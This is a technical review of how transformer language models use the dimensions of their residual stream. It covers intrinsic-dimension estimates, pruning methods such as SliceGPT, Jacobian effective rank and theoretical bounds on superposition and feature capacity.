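Suppose that a layer turns x into y. Every point within a distance ρ of x then ends up within Lρ of y, so the ball around y contains at least as much probability as the ball around x. If ν is the probability after the layer:

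ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ))

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative when ρ is small, reverses the inequality:

log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log L + log ρ)

As ρ goes to 0, log L becomes negligible next to log ρ. The left side approaches the dimension at y and the right side approaches the dimension at x, so the dimension at y can't be higher than at x. A layer can therefore reduce the dimension, for example by mapping a sheet onto a line, but can't increase it.

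Almost every study finds that the estimates rise in the early layers, which Schulte and Rügamer say contradicts the theorem. This objection is strong for the image networks that Ansuini and colleagues studied, because they recorded the complete state of each layer, which depends only on the state of the layer before.

The objection fails for the last token of a language model, because the theorem requires the new state to be a function of the old one, and attention also brings in information from other positions. Suppose that every prompt ends in the word "is" and that the model adds no position vector. Before the first layer, the last token's stream is the same for all prompts, so the data are a single point, with dimension 0. After the first attention layer, the stream also depends on the earlier words and differs between prompts. No function of the last token's old state alone could produce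 this difference, because a function gives the same output whenever its input is the same.

The theorem does apply to the streams at all positions taken together. For a 20-token sequence and a width of 4,096, they form a vector of 81,920 numbers. Selecting the last token's stream from this vector is also a Lipschitz map, so the dimension of that stream can't exceed that of the whole input. This limit is high enough that the last token's dimension can still rise from layer to layer, as it does in the profiles that Cheng and colleagues report.

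Schulte and Rügamer mention that the last token's state draws on earlier positions, but still treat its rising dimension estimates as a violation of the theorem. The same problem affects their results for vision transformers, because they recorded only a special summary token, which normally starts out identical for every image.

### Dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is exactly zero. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts of finite length can be listed, and so can the activations they produce. Each activation that can occur has some positive probability c. A ball of radius r around it has probability at least c, however small r is, and log c / log r goes to 0 as r shrinks. This proof doesn't need the Lipschitz property, and it covers the last token.

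The result is correct but has little bearing on the estimates. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. The gaps between their activations matter only at distances far smaller than those between neighbours in a sample of 10,000. A digital photograph also has dimension zero in this sense. Schulte and Rügamer reply that images approximate something continuous whereas text doesn't, but the estimators use only the distances between sampled points, which are large compared with the gaps in both cases.

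It is therefore more useful to ask how many dimensions the data have at a particular distance, which the Lipschitz theorem doesn't restrict. A ribbon one metre long and a millimetre wide looks like a line if the sampled points are a centimetre apart. If a layer stretches it to a width of one metre, the same number of points will look like a sheet. The ribbon has two dimensions throughout, but the higher estimate correctly reflects the change in its shape. A transformer layer that amplifies weak directions could raise the estimate in the same way.

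### What the estimates follow

To find out what drives the profile, Schulte and Rügamer recorded the last token's activations for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The distances between activations grew through the network. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so the ratios between them moved closer to 1 and the estimates rose. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

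The width can't explain this, since it is the same in every layer. Cosine similarity is also an unlikely cause, since it changed little between layers, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. The activations' length grew along with the distances, but uniform growth would leave the ratios between distances unchanged, so the shape of the cloud must also change.

The entropy of the spectrum, calculated from the variances after centring, matched the GRIDE estimates best. Both rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones. The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank over variances, so effective rank and the GRIDE estimates rise and fall together, though their values can be far apart. The match also held in image networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mostly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, and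 they recommend reporting entropy alongside them.

This is a plausible account of the profile across layers, and it agrees with Chun and colleagues' finding that the participation ratio for last tokens peaks around the middle of the network. But intrinsic and linear dimension can rise and fall together without measuring the same thing. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, varied how sentences were composed and found that intrinsic dimension followed the aspects related to meaning, while linear dimension followed superficial ones. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) likewise warns that intrinsic dimension and effective rank describe different properties and need not agree.

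The two measures also seem to change differently during training. Cheng and colleagues' estimates for Pythia were highest at the end of training, while Li and colleagues found that the effective rank rose and then fell again.

### When the choice of words reverses the result

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that the estimates depend heavily on how many different words the sample contains. They first compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 samples of each. Nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the team used 25 words of each kind, with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

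To isolate the effect, Osman and colleagues built eleven data sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages each. Every passage contained three complete sentences and part of a fourth, ending in a noun. The number of different final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000 across the data sets, while the text before the noun was always different. The team recorded the stream at the final noun and applied GRIDE to the k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours, using six values of k from 16 to 512.

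The explanation is a matter of counting. Activations of the same word in different contexts tend to form a cluster. If a data set has N samples and n different nouns, each noun has m = N/n samples, so a point has at most m − 1 neighbours with the same noun. As long as k is smaller than m, both neighbours can come from the same cluster, and the estimate describes how one word's activation varies with context. Once k reaches m, the farther neighbour must be a different word. The change therefore begins at:

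n = N / k

When k/2 also reaches m, both neighbours must be different words, and the estimate describes how the model arranges words relative to one another.

With 10,000 samples and k = 128, for example, the change should begin at about 78 nouns. With 50 nouns, there are 200 samples of each, so a sample's 64th and 128th neighbours can both have the same noun as the sample. With 100 nouns, there are 100 samples of each, so only the 64th neighbour can. With 250 nouns, there are 40 samples of each, so neither can.

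In all eight models (410 million to 12 billion parameters), the estimates changed where the formula predicted. When the team plotted them against k/m, the curves for all six neighbourhood sizes nearly coincided. Data sets with fewer nouns had a higher estimated dimension below that point and a lower one above it, until the estimates levelled off. The maximum likelihood estimator gave the same pattern, and so did a sample that included verbs, adjectives and other kinds of words.

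Osman and colleagues suggest that estimates are higher with fewer nouns because each cluster then contains more points and so captures more of the ways a word can vary. This fits the bias Schulte and Rügamer measured, since a larger sample of a high-dimensional cluster brings the estimate closer to the true dimension.

The team also checked the assumption that words form clusters. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours had the same noun. In the last layers, the share fell to between 20% and 40% for the most varied data sets, which is still far above chance.

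These results complicate the earlier studies to different degrees. Joshi and colleagues used templated prompts, so almost all the prompts within a task probably end in the same token, and the estimates describe variation around that token. In Cheng and colleagues' samples of 10,000 sequences, a token that ends more than 64 sequences can have all its relevant neighbours in its own cluster. Very common words such as "the" end that many sequences but most words don't, so the estimates mix the two kinds of measurement. However, shuffling the text doesn't change the word frequencies, so differences in vocabulary can't explain why the peak disappeared.

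The middle-layer peak also appeared in Osman and colleagues' data, whether the neighbours were the same word or different words, so it is unlikely to be a product of the sampling. Data sets near the point of change had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which the team considers an artefact. The weaker late peak in Cheng and colleagues' profiles might partly have the same cause.

### Whether 1–3% can be read as utilisation

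Using the estimated intrinsic dimension to measure how much of the stream is used assumes that each local coordinate takes up one direction of the stream. This assumption can be badly wrong for clusters of the kind Osman and colleagues describe. Suppose a stream of width 4,096 holds clusters for 200 words, and each cluster varies in 20 directions orthogonal to those of all the others. Together, the clusters take up 4,000 directions, or almost 98% of the width, but an estimate based on neighbours within a cluster would be at most 20, or 0.5% of the width.

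The 1–3% therefore measures local variation, not how much of the residual stream the model uses, and the remaining 97–99% isn't free space. An estimate of 20 means that an activation differs from its neighbours in a given sample in roughly 20 ways. The directions of these differences can change with the word, topic and context, and a single curved shape can extend through many more directions than it has coordinates. Mabrok found that the activations curve very little within small neighbourhoods, but a shape that is nearly flat in every small neighbourhood can still bend a long way over larger distances.

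Mabrok nevertheless draws practical conclusions from the figure, including that designers could remove 50% to 90% of the parameters in late layers with almost no loss. Mabrok didn't test this, and the existing results for GPT-2 small are evidence against it. The maximum likelihood estimate for that model's final layer is only 11.2. If 11 directions were enough there, the 32 directions of highest variance should be more than enough, but keeping only those 32 badly damaged the model's predictions in Quemy's test.

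## What happens when directions are removed or disturbed

Variance and neighbour distances describe where activations lie. To find out what a model depends on, researchers delete directions from the stream or push activations along them and measure how the output changes. Cutting 10% of the width at every layer lowers most models' accuracy on standard tests by a few per cent, and a 30% cut usually lowers it far more. A calculation that follows a tiny push through all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B singles out only about seven of its 4,096 directions. This doesn't contradict the deletion results, because the calculation doesn't count the directions a model needs.

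### Slicing off the weakest directions

The rows and columns of a weight matrix correspond to coordinates, so it is easy to delete a coordinate of the stream but not an arbitrary direction. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) therefore rotates the stream first, so that the directions to be deleted become coordinates. The rotation doesn't change the model's output if the weights are adjusted to match. The rescaling step before each layer is unaffected because, in its simplest form, it divides the vector by its length, which rotation preserves. LayerNorm includes other operations, but these can be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices.

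The team ran each model on 1,024 passages and computed the principal components of the stream at each layer, without centring. They rotated the stream to align its coordinates with these components, then deleted the last coordinates along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation is essential, because when they instead deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions.

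The original plan was to use one rotation for the whole network, but the activations at different layers didn't line up. Each block therefore got its own rotation, and an extra matrix between blocks converts one set of coordinates into the next. As a result, the deleted directions differ between blocks, and a direction with little variance at one layer may have much more at another.

The table shows the perplexity of four models on Wikipedia text after cuts of different sizes.

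| Model | Width | Intact | 10% cut | 20% cut | 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 768 | 27.64 | 29.34 | 34.26 | 43.98 |
| OPT 66B | 9,216 | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.57 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 5.47 | 5.89 | 6.64 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.25 | 5.05 |

OPT 66B performed almost as well with nearly a third of its width removed. The Llama 2 models degraded more, and removing half the width raised perplexity to 17.17 in the 7B model and 8.86 in the 70B model. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the difference to the spectrum, which is flatter in Llama 2 7B than in OPT 6.7B, leaving fewer negligible directions.

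Variance was still an imperfect guide to how much to remove from each layer. Removing the same share of variance from every layer, instead of the same number of directions, gave slightly better results for the four OPT models tested but worse results for all three Llama 2 models. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity after a cut of about 25% was 7.63 with equal shares of variance removed, compared with 6.84 with equal numbers of directions removed.

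Some of the accuracy lost when dimensions are removed comes from weights that no longer fit the narrower stream, rather than from having too few dimensions. Removing 30% of the stream's dimensions lowered Llama 2 70B's average accuracy on five tests from 76.6% to 71.7%. Brief fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples raised it to 74.3% without restoring any dimensions, though it probably helped that the examples resemble the test questions.

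The table also makes the method look better than it is, because the team chose the directions using the same kind of text they tested on. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, applied SliceGPT to Llama 2 7B with directions chosen on educational web pages. After a 20% cut, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.68, compared with 6.64 in the table. Evidently, many directions along which activations hardly vary on one kind of text matter on another.

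### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

Thrash and colleagues also developed a method that takes the output's sensitivity into account. They measure damage by the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's output probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. For a small change δ to the stream:

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. If C is the matrix of average squared activations, the estimated cost of deleting a single direction u is, up to a constant:

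cost(u) = (uᵀCu) × (uᵀHu)

This is essentially Salfati's product of variance and sensitivity. The problem has no simple exact solution for hundreds of directions at once, so the team minimises an upper bound on the loss.

The new method gave lower perplexity than SliceGPT in all five models tested, at every size of cut. The table shows the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on seven mostly multiple-choice tests and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

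| Width removed | Average, SliceGPT | Average, output-aware | GSM8K, SliceGPT | GSM8K, output-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 68.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 10% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| 20% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 52.8% | 55.1% |

The improvement is small compared with the total loss. Another 10,000 optimisation steps for each set of directions raised the average after a 30% cut only from 55.7% to 56.0%. A poor choice of directions therefore explains little of the damage, at least by this criterion, which ignores interactions between tokens and between layers. Maths scores fall more than scores on the multiple-choice tests, where a model can still guess.

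The damage varies widely between models. After a 10% cut with SliceGPT, the KL divergence was 0.92 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 for Llama 2 7B and 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. The first two have the same width, but Meta trained the newer one on several times as much text, which might have left it with less spare capacity. The low figure for the 3B model, which is also newer than Llama 2, doesn't fit that explanation.

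Other methods, such as RotPruner and DenoiseRotator, learn their rotations instead of computing them from principal components. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) notes that, like SliceGPT, they add parameters because some rotations can't be merged into the existing weights.

### Directions that the vocabulary hardly reads

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to rank directions by their overall effect on the token scores. Cancedda divided the directions of the Llama 2 models into 20 bands of 5% each and called the band with the weakest effect "dark". In Llama 2 13B, which has a width of 5,120, the dark band contains 256 directions.

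In the early and middle layers of Llama 2 13B, deleting dark directions raised the loss more than deleting random ones, so the dark band holds more than noise. The main reason is the massive activation on the first token, which attention heads use as a sink. The MLP layer in block 3 creates this activation by adding a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark band.

Cancedda confirmed this by swapping the dark part of each token's stream with that of the token at the same position in another text. Llama 2 starts every text with the same special token, so the swap changed every stream except the first. The swap did not cause the extra damage that removing the dark band had caused, but deleting the dark part of only the first token's stream did.

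Cancedda then kept the dark band and deleted the five bands just above it, which make up 25% of all directions, after layer 12. The average loss on 405 web passages rose from 2.47 to 2.74. Based on results like this, Cancedda suggests that the model may use the stream at less than full capacity, at least in some layers.

That reading is generous, because deleting the directions at only one layer raises perplexity by 31%. However, apart from one very large value, the singular values of the unembedding matrix decline noticeably only at the very end, so they gave no particular reason to think the deleted bands were unimportant. Deleting a quarter chosen for its small effect on the model would probably have raised perplexity less.

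Cancedda originally expected models to put long-range information in dark directions, where it wouldn't disturb the next prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found evidence for a similar idea in models the size of GPT-2 small. What these models' attention layers add to the stream has almost no direct effect on the final prediction. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention heads pass between tokens by 10° towards the directions the output reads. This did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with those of other tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05.

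Oskin concludes that attention works outside the output directions because averaging over tokens would otherwise blur their predictions. The experiment doesn't show how many directions attention uses for this, but it gives another reason not to assume that directions with little direct effect on the output are unused.

### Following a small push through the layers

Instead of deleting directions, which is a drastic change, Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the effect of an extremely small change to the stream. If the stream entering block ℓ changes by a small vector δ, the stream leaving it changes by Jδ, where J is the block's Jacobian. In Llama 3.1 8B, J is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output coordinate i per unit change in input coordinate j. Because each block adds its result to the stream, J is the sum of the identity matrix,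 which passes δ on unaltered, and a matrix that gives the change in what the block adds.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of those of its 32 blocks:

P = J₃₁ J₃₀ ⋯ J₁ J₀

The singular value decomposition of P gives 4,096 orthogonal input directions. Each direction's singular value is the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks a small change along it. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise these factors with the effective rank, using the squared factors as the shares.

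The effective rank was 436 for Llama's last block alone but 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. It was 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 blocks and a width of 2,560. For OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released its initial random weights, the effective rank over all blocks was 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so the narrowing is largely a result of training.

To save computation, only the 512 largest singular values were kept when multiplying Jacobians, so no product could have an effective rank above 512. This cap hardly affects the result of 6.7, but it probably makes the 326 much too low. Training may therefore reduce the effective rank by far more than the factor of eight that these numbers imply. The same cap applies to the 436 for Llama's last block.

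To find the cause of the narrowing, they rewrote each Jacobian as a matrix with only zeros below the diagonal. The diagonal entries scale directions separately, while the entries above the diagonal turn a change along one direction into a change along others. Llama's effective rank, 7.1 in this test, rose to 45.4 when they removed the entries above the diagonal, fell to 2.5 when they doubled them, and rose to 216 when they replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size. The narrowing thus depends on how the blocks have learned to pass changes from one direction to another.

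### Whether this limits the number of features

Effective rank describes how unequal the singular values are, not how many directions get through. It therefore doesn't support Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that this bottleneck sets an upper limit on how many independent features one forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output.

Suppose a network stretches changes along five directions by a factor of 175 and passes on changes along the other 4,091 at their original size. Its effective rank is 6.7, the same as Llama's, although it doesn't shrink changes in any direction. The effective rank is this low because the calculation squares the singular values, so the five stretched directions make up 97% of the total. With unsquared singular values, as in Wang and colleagues' measurements of activations, the same network's effective rank would be about 2,000.

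The real spectrum is probably less favourable than this example. In each of Llama's first five blocks, the most stretched direction grows about a million times as much as the least stretched one. A change that shrinks enough will be lost to rounding error, but many directions could lie between these extremes and still carry usable information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts produce different internal states, so in exact arithmetic no information about the prompt would be lost, but this doesn't show that later layers use all of it.

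Effective depth, a measure of how many distinct states the stream passes through, can be misread in the same way. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) prove in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that even if all L layers add completely unrelated updates, the measure is only 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. The stream accumulates updates, so successive states are similar even when every layer contributes something new.

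A Jacobian also describes the network only near one activation, and the sensitive directions may differ from text to text. If each text had seven of its own, 600 texts would be enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions. The test with the triangular matrices used Jacobians averaged over 1,000 texts, which can hide such differences because opposite effects in different texts cancel out.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for the averaged Jacobians used in Anthropic's work on verbalizable representations. They prove that averaging favours directions whose effects are similar across contexts and suppresses the rest. In four open models, the singular values of the averaged Jacobian differed clearly from those of the individual Jacobians.

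Some evidence suggests that sensitivity is fairly stable across tokens. Thrash and colleagues computed separate sensitivity matrices for 128 tokens and compared them with the average over their data set. The separate matrices and the average gave nearly the same ranking of candidate sets of directions to delete. But each set contained many directions, and the researchers summed the damage over all 128 tokens, so individual tokens could still differ greatly.

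*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes one prompt at a time instead of averaging. It holds the nonlinear parts of the network at their values for that prompt, which leaves a linear map from each input token to the output. For a prompt about a bridge near San Francisco, these maps had very low rank in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and their strongest directions corresponded to words such as "Golden Gate". Low rank can therefore appear without averaging. But a single prediction should depend on only a few things, and predictions for other prompts may depend on different ones.

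Fernando and Guitchounts' calculation leaves out the other tokens, which is its most serious omission. They passed the last token's activation through each block by itself, so every attention head had to put its full weight on that token. In the real model, most heads put most of their weight on other tokens. The calculation also leaves out that a change in the stream can alter which tokens a head attends to and can affect the predictions at later positions.

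It also starts at the embedding, whereas most features enter the stream later, when a layer computes them, so they pass through fewer blocks. The early blocks reduce effective rank most steeply, so a feature that first appears in block 16 avoids much of that reduction.

### Why the other directions still matter

In Wang and colleagues' loss-recovery test, 96.9% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B's middle layer were necessary to recover 99% of the loss. This seems to contradict the low rank, but the size of the remaining 1% helps explain it. Llama has no bias terms, so if its stream were zero at every position, it would give all of its roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability, for a loss of 11.8. If the intact model's loss is about 2, then 1% of the difference is about 0.1. Deleting the 126 or so weakest directions therefore raises the loss by about 0.1, which is less than 0.001 per direction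 but enough to raise perplexity by about 10%.

Cancedda deleted a quarter of the residual stream's directions after layer 12 of Llama 2 13B, and the model still recovered about 97% of the loss by the same measure. Whether a model appears to use almost all of the stream's directions or only three quarters of them therefore depends partly on how large a drop in performance one accepts.

The Jacobian calculation would miss this kind of dependence. It gives almost no weight to thousands of weak directions, even if their combined effect on the output is large. It also measures changes in the final stream rather than in the predictions. Some of Llama's seven strongest directions could change the final stream a lot but have little effect on the next word, if they feed into directions that the predictions don't need, like the two dominant ones in GPT-2's final layer.

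The sensitivity matrix that Thrash and colleagues use avoids this last problem, because it measures how a change affects the output probabilities and includes the change's effect on later tokens. When their method removed 10% of the width of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with directions chosen on a broad collection of web text, perplexity rose from 7.2 to 11.5. If the output depended on the same seven directions for every text, the cut would have barely raised perplexity.

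## What theory says about packing many features into a fixed width

Even if a transformer needs nearly every direction in its residual stream, the stream can have room for more features, because features can share directions with some interference. In the simplest theoretical model, the interference depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the transformer can represent. Computing with tightly packed features is harder than storing them, and the number of weights limits how much of this computation a transformer can do. The width also limits which sets of next-token probabilities it can output.

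### Unused dimensions and unused capacity

A stream of width 4,096 could hold 4,096 features in orthogonal directions, with ten of them active on any given token. Over a large body of text, the activations would vary along every direction, and deleting any direction would destroy a feature. Although every dimension is in use, the stream has capacity for thousands more features in directions that overlap slightly with the existing ones. With only ten features active at a time, the overlap would cause little noise.

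A subspace can also be full while most of the residual stream is unused. For example, if a model keeps 100 quantities that are always active in a subspace of 100 dimensions, that subspace has no room for another, but the other 3,996 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions are unused. Estimating capacity requires knowing how many features are active at once and how much noise the later layers can tolerate.

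### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space of d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. For two random unit vectors, the chance that their overlap (the absolute value of their dot product) exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). A set of n vectors contains about n²/2 pairs, so a set with no overlap above ε exists if n is below roughly exp(dε²/4). For a width of 4,096, this gives about 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, and about 10 billion with overlaps of at most 0.15.

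Small overlaps between these directions add up, so a model couldn't use all of them at the same time. It doesn't have to, because most features are inactive on most inputs.

A nonlinear function can also remove small amounts of noise. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With a bias of −0.3, a noisy reading of 0.2 becomes 0. A reading of 1 becomes 0.7, which later weights can scale back up. The same networks without the ReLU never used superposition, no matter how rare the features were.

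### The noise on one reading

Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1 and its own random direction eⱼ. The stream is the sum of these k unit vectors. To read another feature i, a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with eᵢ. The result should be 0, but it is:

noise = Σ eᵢ · eⱼ, where j runs over the k active features

To find the typical size of one term, rotate the space so that eᵢ lies along the first coordinate. The term is then the first coordinate of eⱼ. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and in a random direction no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the term has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The k terms are independent, so their variances add:

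standard deviation of the noise = √(k/d)

In a stream of width 4,096, 50 active features give a standard deviation of 0.11. If a second process adds 50 more, the standard deviation rises to 0.16. Giving each process its own half of the stream wouldn't help, because 50 features in 2,048 dimensions also give 0.16.

If a layer treats every reading above 0.5 as an active feature, this increase in noise from 0.11 to 0.16 raises the number of false alarms among a million inactive features from about 3 to about 700. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut false alarms to about 4, but the layer would then miss about 3 of the 100 active features.

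Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out the width at which a single threshold reads all m features correctly, when the directions and the set of k active features are both random:

d ≈ k (√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))²

For a million features, the formula gives about 3,200 dimensions when 50 features are active and 6,900 when 100 are. It is exact only in the limit of very many features. The paper's adjustment for finite numbers lowers these widths to about 2,300 and 5,000. By either calculation, a stream of width 4,096 can handle 50 active features but not 100.

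The 50 and 100 are round numbers chosen for illustration, and features in real models also differ in strength. In general, the variance of the noise is the sum of the features' squared strengths, divided by d. If the second process's features had half the strength of the first's, they would raise the noise only from 0.11 to 0.12, but they would also be harder to read.

### Trained directions and better readouts

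Training doesn't choose directions at random, but it can't reduce the average overlap by much. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a lower bound on the largest overlap between m unit vectors in d dimensions. The same bound applies to the average squared overlap:

average squared overlap ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

Pairs of random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine similarity of 1/d. The best arrangement cuts this average by about half when there are twice as many features as dimensions, but by only about 10% with ten times as many and 1% with 100 times as many.

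Training can bring the noise far below √(k/d) by giving orthogonal directions to features that often occur together and the same directions to features that never do. The noise can also exceed √(k/d), for example when related features have similar directions and are active at the same time.

A model can also read a feature along a different direction from the one it writes it along. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose writing directions overlap. If the direction for reading "cat" is orthogonal to the one for writing "happy", and vice versa, neither feature interferes with reading the other.

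When there are many more features than dimensions, no choice of directions removes all the interference between features. Garg and colleagues proved that if every feature must be read accurately for every possible set of k active features, the width must grow almost as fast as k². In the worst sets, the active features' overlaps with the feature being read all have the same sign, so the interference grows with k instead of √k. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each readout hardly changes the required width.

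The random case seems a better guide to language models, which only have to be right on most texts. But features in real text don't occur at random, so the true requirement could lie between the two.

A decoder that considers all the features together needs less width. If it searches for the smallest set of features that explains the whole vector, about 2k log(m/k) dimensions are typically enough to recover k active features out of m, according to a result that Li and colleagues cite. That is about 1,000 dimensions for 50 active features out of a million, compared with 3,200 when each feature is detected with a separate threshold. The result assumes noise-free activations, and the search takes many steps, which a single neuron in the next layer can't carry out.

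### Computing with packed features

A model also has to combine features into new ones. Theorists usually study the logical AND, which is active only when both of its inputs are. A neuron could use it to detect that a text is both a recipe and in French.

Computing the AND of every pair of m features takes about m²/2 neurons if each pair has its own neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that needs far fewer. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and becomes active if at least two of them are present. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging over all the neurons that receive both features. Other active features also activate some of these neurons, but if few features are active, the average stays close to the right answer.

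The errors grow when one such layer feeds into another, so Hänni and colleagues alternate these layers with others that reduce the errors. A network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5 over many layers. They cite weak evidence that trained models also correct errors, namely that small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affect its output.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, improved the construction and proved that no network can do much better. The simplest version of their proof counts the possible tasks. A network design that can compute any list of m ANDs needs different weights for each list. Specifying one list takes about m log m bits, so the weights must hold at least that many. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be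 at least about √(m log m).

Such a layer can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons this is roughly 2 million, although the theorem leaves out a constant factor that could change the figure considerably. By contrast, the number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its size.

In the table, O(x) means at most a constant times x, Ω(x) means at least a constant times x, and Õ(x) means the same as O(x) but ignores powers of log m.

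| Task | Size needed | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store m features and recover them with any decoder | O(k log(m/k)) dimensions | No noise, and the decoder can search | Garg and colleagues |
| Store m features and read each one linearly | O(k² log m) dimensions, and at least Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) | Readings must be accurate for every set of k active features | Garg and colleagues |
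| Read the ANDs of all pairs of m features from one vector | 2k log m to 16k log m dimensions | Random directions, a random active set, log k much smaller than log m | Li and colleagues |
| Imitate a logical circuit of width m over many layers | Õ(m^(2/3)) neurons per layer | On/off features, a small fixed number active, rare errors allowed | Hänni and colleagues |
| Compute any chosen list of m ANDs | O(√m log m) neurons, and at least Ω(√(m log m)) | On/off features, a small fixed number active, a fixed number of bits per weight | Adler and Shavit |

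The range in the third row depends on the threshold and on what counts as success. Getting every AND right with high probability takes 2k log m dimensions with the best common threshold. Bringing the expected number of errors to zero takes 16k log m dimensions with the threshold at the midpoint. The expected number of errors can be large even when errors are very unlikely, because one unusually noisy feature causes errors in every AND that uses it.

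These formulas describe how the requirements grow, but most of them are of little use for estimating what a particular model needs. One of Hänni and colleagues' constructions needs a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸. For a million features, that factor alone is more than a billion.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* extends the analysis from single ANDs to small networks, or circuits, that run inside a larger one. If each circuit has width c and at most z circuits are active at once, a network of width d can hold about this many, ignoring logarithms:

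number of circuits ≈ d² / (z²c²)

This formula covers the worst case. For a typical error, z replaces z². Doubling the number of circuits that run at once therefore halves the number the network can hold in the typical case and quarters it in the worst case.

Most of the error comes from circuits that should be inactive. Active circuits leak a little signal into them, and their weights carry this signal to the next layer, where some of it returns to the active circuits as noise. The largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer on, so single-layer toy experiments can miss them. The analysis assumes that inactive circuits can be insensitive to small disturbances, and its network has no residual stream.

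Attention layers have a similar limit. An attention head compares tokens using two short vectors, a query and a key. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) examines how long these vectors must be for one layer to recognise a given number of relations between items. Up to logarithmic factors, the total key length over all heads must grow with the number of relations divided by the stream's width, so halving the width roughly doubles the key length needed. Splitting the same total length among several heads reduces interference, even when each token needs to attend to only one other. In Adler's single-layer experiments, performance rose sharply near the predicted size.

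In both the AND and attention results, the lower bound comes from the number of weights. A stream could therefore have room for more features while the layers around it lack the weights to compute them.

### Interference and the benefit of width

The variance k/d in the noise formula keeps falling as d grows, so a wider stream should always help a little. Liu and colleagues argue that this is a major reason larger language models predict text better.

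Researchers trained toy networks like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with some features much more common than others, and varied the weight decay to control how many features each network kept. When a network kept only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the dropped ones occurred. When it kept all of them in superposition, its loss fell in proportion to 1/d, where d is the network's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. The loss also rose roughly in proportion to k, the number of active features, as the k/d formula predicts.

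Liu and colleagues then examined GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d as the width d increased. They also split each model's loss into a part that depends on width and a part that doesn't. The width-dependent part fell as 1/d^0.91 (±0.04 in the exponent), so doubling the width would remove about 47% of it.

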